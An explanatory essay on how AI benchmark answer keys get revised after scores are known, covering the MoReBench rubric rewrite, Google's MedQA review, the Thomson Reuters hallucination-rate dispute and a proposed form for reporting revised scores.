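The rewritten criteria seem to have become too easy. Zhu and Lazar scored five models separately on the changed and unchanged criteria. For the three larger models, the average on the changed criteria rose from 58.5% to 96.3%, while the average on the unchanged ones stayed at about 87%. The rewritten criteria are therefore about 9.5 points easier than the unchanged ones. We would expect the two averages to be close if the rewriting had only brought narrow criteria up to the standard of those that passed the check. Since 44% of the criteria changed, the difference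 accounts for about four points of the three models' 17-point gain (0.44 × 9.5 ≈ 4.2). The narrow criteria may have dealt with easier subjects, which would explain part of the difference.

The number of criteria rejected also depends on the model. When Zhu and Lazar had three models check the experts' criteria for 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43% and Kimi K2.5 30%. Only 24% of the criteria were rejected by all three. Each model also had to work out what a good response contains, and the result may have resembled its own responses. The same circularity makes language models risky adjudicators on moral questions. Models did every check that Zhu and Lazar report, so there is no independent evidence that philosophers would accept the new wordings.

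Two results suggest that the rewritten key is less able to distinguish models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The spread between the best and worst models fell from 11.7 to 7.6 points, but scores always bunch together as they approach 100. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5 times as many points as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original key and 1.9 times as many on the rewritten one. Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion parameters, scored 89.0 on the rewritten key, but the original key was also poor at separating large models from small ones. Qwen 3.5 9B beat a version with 397 billion parameters on the original key.

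The original scores probably understate how often models mention what a good answer should. Even without any new wordings, the three larger models score about 87% on the criteria that passed the check, compared with 74% on the full original key. But 89.3 is not a reliable estimate of how well models reason about morality, because a key limited to what most good answers contain can be used to identify poor answers but not to separate good answers from excellent ones.

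### Google's review of a medical exam

A developer can fairly correct an answer key after seeing its model's score. In 2024, Google's Med-Gemini, a medical AI system, scored 91.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Khaled Saab and his colleagues then had at least three US physicians review every test question, including those the model had answered correctly.

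The physicians agreed unanimously that about 7.4% of the questions lacked necessary information, had a wrong label or allowed more than one answer. Without those questions, the score rose to 91.8%. Removing every question that a majority of the physicians found defective discarded about a fifth of the exam and raised the score to 92.9%. The team published both results, so readers can see how much the score depended on the voting rule.

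The gain was small partly because the review also removed questions on which the model had agreed with the label. The published percentages imply that Med-Gemini had agreed with the label on roughly 82% of the defective questions. If the team had reviewed only the answers marked wrong, it would have removed about 17 questions instead of 94, and the score would have risen to about 92.4%, nearly doubling the gain.

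Google still had an interest in the result, and it chose the physicians. But the exam questions are public, so another developer could repeat the review with its own panel.

### Thomson Reuters and the two hallucination rates

Outsiders can't repeat a test that a company keeps private. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, describe a dispute over a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters. The company had marketed the tool as avoiding hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, but an academic study found that it hallucinated on 33% of the questions. Thomson Reuters replied with an error rate of about 10% from internal testing, a figure it had not published until then.

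The company responded with another test rather than revising the study's key, so both figures could be accurate. If the tool hallucinates on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, a test with 80% hard questions would give a rate of 33%, and one with 14% hard questions would give about 10%. The lower figure might then be a good guide for a lawyer who mostly looks up simple points, but relying on it could be dangerous when researching an unsettled question.

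The two sides may also have counted errors differently. The academic study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the sources it cited didn't support it. A company that counted only false answers would get a lower hallucination rate from the same questions. Guha and colleagues rightly point out that nobody can explain the difference without knowing how Thomson Reuters built its test, though two of them, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, aren't neutral because they also worked on the academic study.

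An independent body could resolve the dispute by running the tool on both sets of questions and grading all the answers under both definitions. If the rate changed mainly with the questions, the body could then check which set better resembles lawyers' real work. If the rate changed mainly with the definition, buyers could decide whether an unsupported citation matters to them.

### Who controls the key

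Guha and colleagues argue that whoever runs a legal benchmark has wide discretion, from defining the task to deciding what to publish, and that incentives affect those choices. They cite Paxton AI, a legal technology company that announced over 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The questions were only about whether one court case had explicitly overruled another, a task so easy that simple word-counting programs score almost perfectly.

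Google used a nonstandard way of prompting Gemini on the general-knowledge test MMLU and reported a better score than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 scored higher under standard conditions. Changing the procedure can thus help a developer as much as changing the answer key, so an evaluator who revises one should hold the other fixed.

Guha and colleagues consider three ways to organize public benchmarks for legal AI, depending on funding: government testing, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for face recognition, industry consortia, and academic grants. Each would handle a disputed answer key differently. A government agency is independent of the companies it tests, but it may be slow to correct a label after the law changes. An academic team can publish every change, but there may be nobody to answer complaints once the grant runs out.

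A consortium of vendors has money and access to practicing lawyers, but its members all benefit from high scores. They would quickly notice a revision that favored one of them, but might all welcome one that made every product look better to law firms. Buyers need votes on the body that approves changes, because they lose if the key becomes too easy.

MoReBench's owners plan to keep half of the dilemmas private so that developers can't train on them. If the owners revise the key, outsiders won't be able to check whether they have corrected the same faults in the private half.

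### Testing a suspicious revision

The cases above suggest five questions to ask about any key that someone revised after seeing the scores.

| Question | How to find out | The MoReBench rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Do deliberately bad answers also gain? | Grade fluent but bad answers on both keys. | Not reported |
| Do rival systems gain equally? | Rescore every system, not just the one whose developer complained. | Yes, within four points |
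| Did anyone re-examine favorable labels? | Count the reviewed labels or criteria that the systems already met. | Yes for narrow wording, but not for vague wording |
| Do blinded outsiders prefer the new key? | Show experts both versions in random order, without saying which is new. | No human check reported |
| Does the key still separate strong answers from weak ones? | Grade answers whose quality experts have already judged. | Not reported for the experts' essays |

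One way to test a revised rubric is to grade an essay that sounds thoughtful but was written for another dilemma. If an essay about a chess tutor scores 5% on the original climbing rubric and 35% on the new one, the new criteria give credit for empty phrases about weighing values. A similar check would be useful for Zhu and Lazar's other main result. They had models write their own rubrics and, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, these scored 81% to 89% for how much of the experts' rubrics they covered. Yet LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored 86.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%. Either small models can identify most of the moral considerations, or the grader accepts loose matches. Comparing each expert rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would help show which.

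Equal gains are good evidence against favoritism, but they don't show whether the key has become too easy, because a more lenient key helps every system. Unequal gains don't prove favoritism. If only one developer's model accounted for a change in the law, a correct revision would help that model alone. When gains are unequal, the evaluator should ask what text or fact supports each change to the key.

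For the blinded comparison, philosophers who had no part in MoReBench could read 200 of the changed criteria next to the originals. They would say which version a good answer should meet and whether the two make the same moral point. If they preferred the new version for 120 of the 200, or 60%, the margin of error would be about seven points, small enough to show that the rewriting helped more often than it hurt. They would still need to reject the bad rewrites one by one, because a criterion that now makes a different point shouldn't be kept even if the rewrites are better on average.

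The last question is the most important for MoReBench, and experts have already written the essays needed to answer it: 30 weak, 30 medium and 60 strong. An evaluator could grade them all on both keys and count how often the strong essay outscores the weak one on the same dilemma. If it does so 28 times out of 30 on the original key and 27 on the new one, the rewriting has done little harm. If it does so only 18 times on the new key, which is little better than chance, the higher model scores are not good evidence of better answers.

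Some benchmark builders remove easy criteria automatically. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial research reports, started with 14,450 candidate criteria. Its builders kept the 3,687 on which three AI judges agreed about every report, then dropped about 30% of those because they didn't distinguish between products well enough, leaving 2,600. The builders note that rubrics written without such limits tend to contain broad checks that many reports satisfy.

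Dropping criteria that don't separate models would be risky for ethics questions. The climbing rubric takes off points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya. Perhaps no current model would recommend this, so the criterion wouldn't separate them, but an evaluator would want to know if a later model did. It is safer to keep such criteria and report them separately from the score used to rank models.

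MoReBench's owners could also avoid the problem of known scores, because Chiu and colleagues used only the 500 public dilemmas in their published experiments. A panel of philosophers could register a rule for repairing both narrow and vague criteria, as in the model protocol, and apply it to the private half before anyone scores a model on it. If models then scored close to 90% on the repaired private rubrics, and the weak essays still scored badly on rubrics repaired under the same rule, Zhu and Lazar's conclusion would be much harder to dispute.

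### A form for reporting revised scores

Anyone who revises an answer key should publish the original and revised scores together, along with how many label changes raised each system's score and how many lowered it. Here is an example for an invented benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about consumer law, after a panel changed 60 labels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original key | 81.0% | 84.0% |
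| Errors that became correct answers | 38 | 25 |
| Correct answers that became errors | 22 | 35 |
| Score on the revised key | 82.6% | 83.0% |

The counts show that the panel changed far more than 16 labels, even though Model A's net gain was only 16 answers. Readers can also use the counts as a quick check on the method. If Model A had gained 38 answers and lost none, they would have reason to suspect that someone had reviewed only its failures. For a rubric, the evaluator would count how many criteria became easier to meet and how many became harder, and record how the changes affected each system.

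Below the table, the evaluator should state:

- who asked for the revision, and whether they gain from it
- how many labels the panel reviewed, including those that every system matched
- who chose the panel, and whether its members knew the scores
- which rule the panel applied, and whether anyone had written it down before the scores were known
- how the deliberately bad answers scored on both keys

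The evaluator should also publish a log of every change. An invented entry for the climbing rubric might read:

> Change 17, made on 3 March 2027, replaced a criterion that required an answer to mention the risk to the team's grant. The new criterion requires an answer to name at least one serious downside of turning back, because a good answer may discuss the lost medical research instead. A reader proposed the change, and two of three philosophers approved it without knowing the scores. The third objected that the grant affects everyone on the team. Four of the 13 graded answers changed from fail to pass on this criterion, and none changed from pass to fail.

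A reader who agrees with the third philosopher can use the log to undo change 17 and recalculate the scores. This only works if the evaluator also keeps the old key and every graded answer available. If the questions are private, an independent reviewer can hold the full log until the evaluator retires them.
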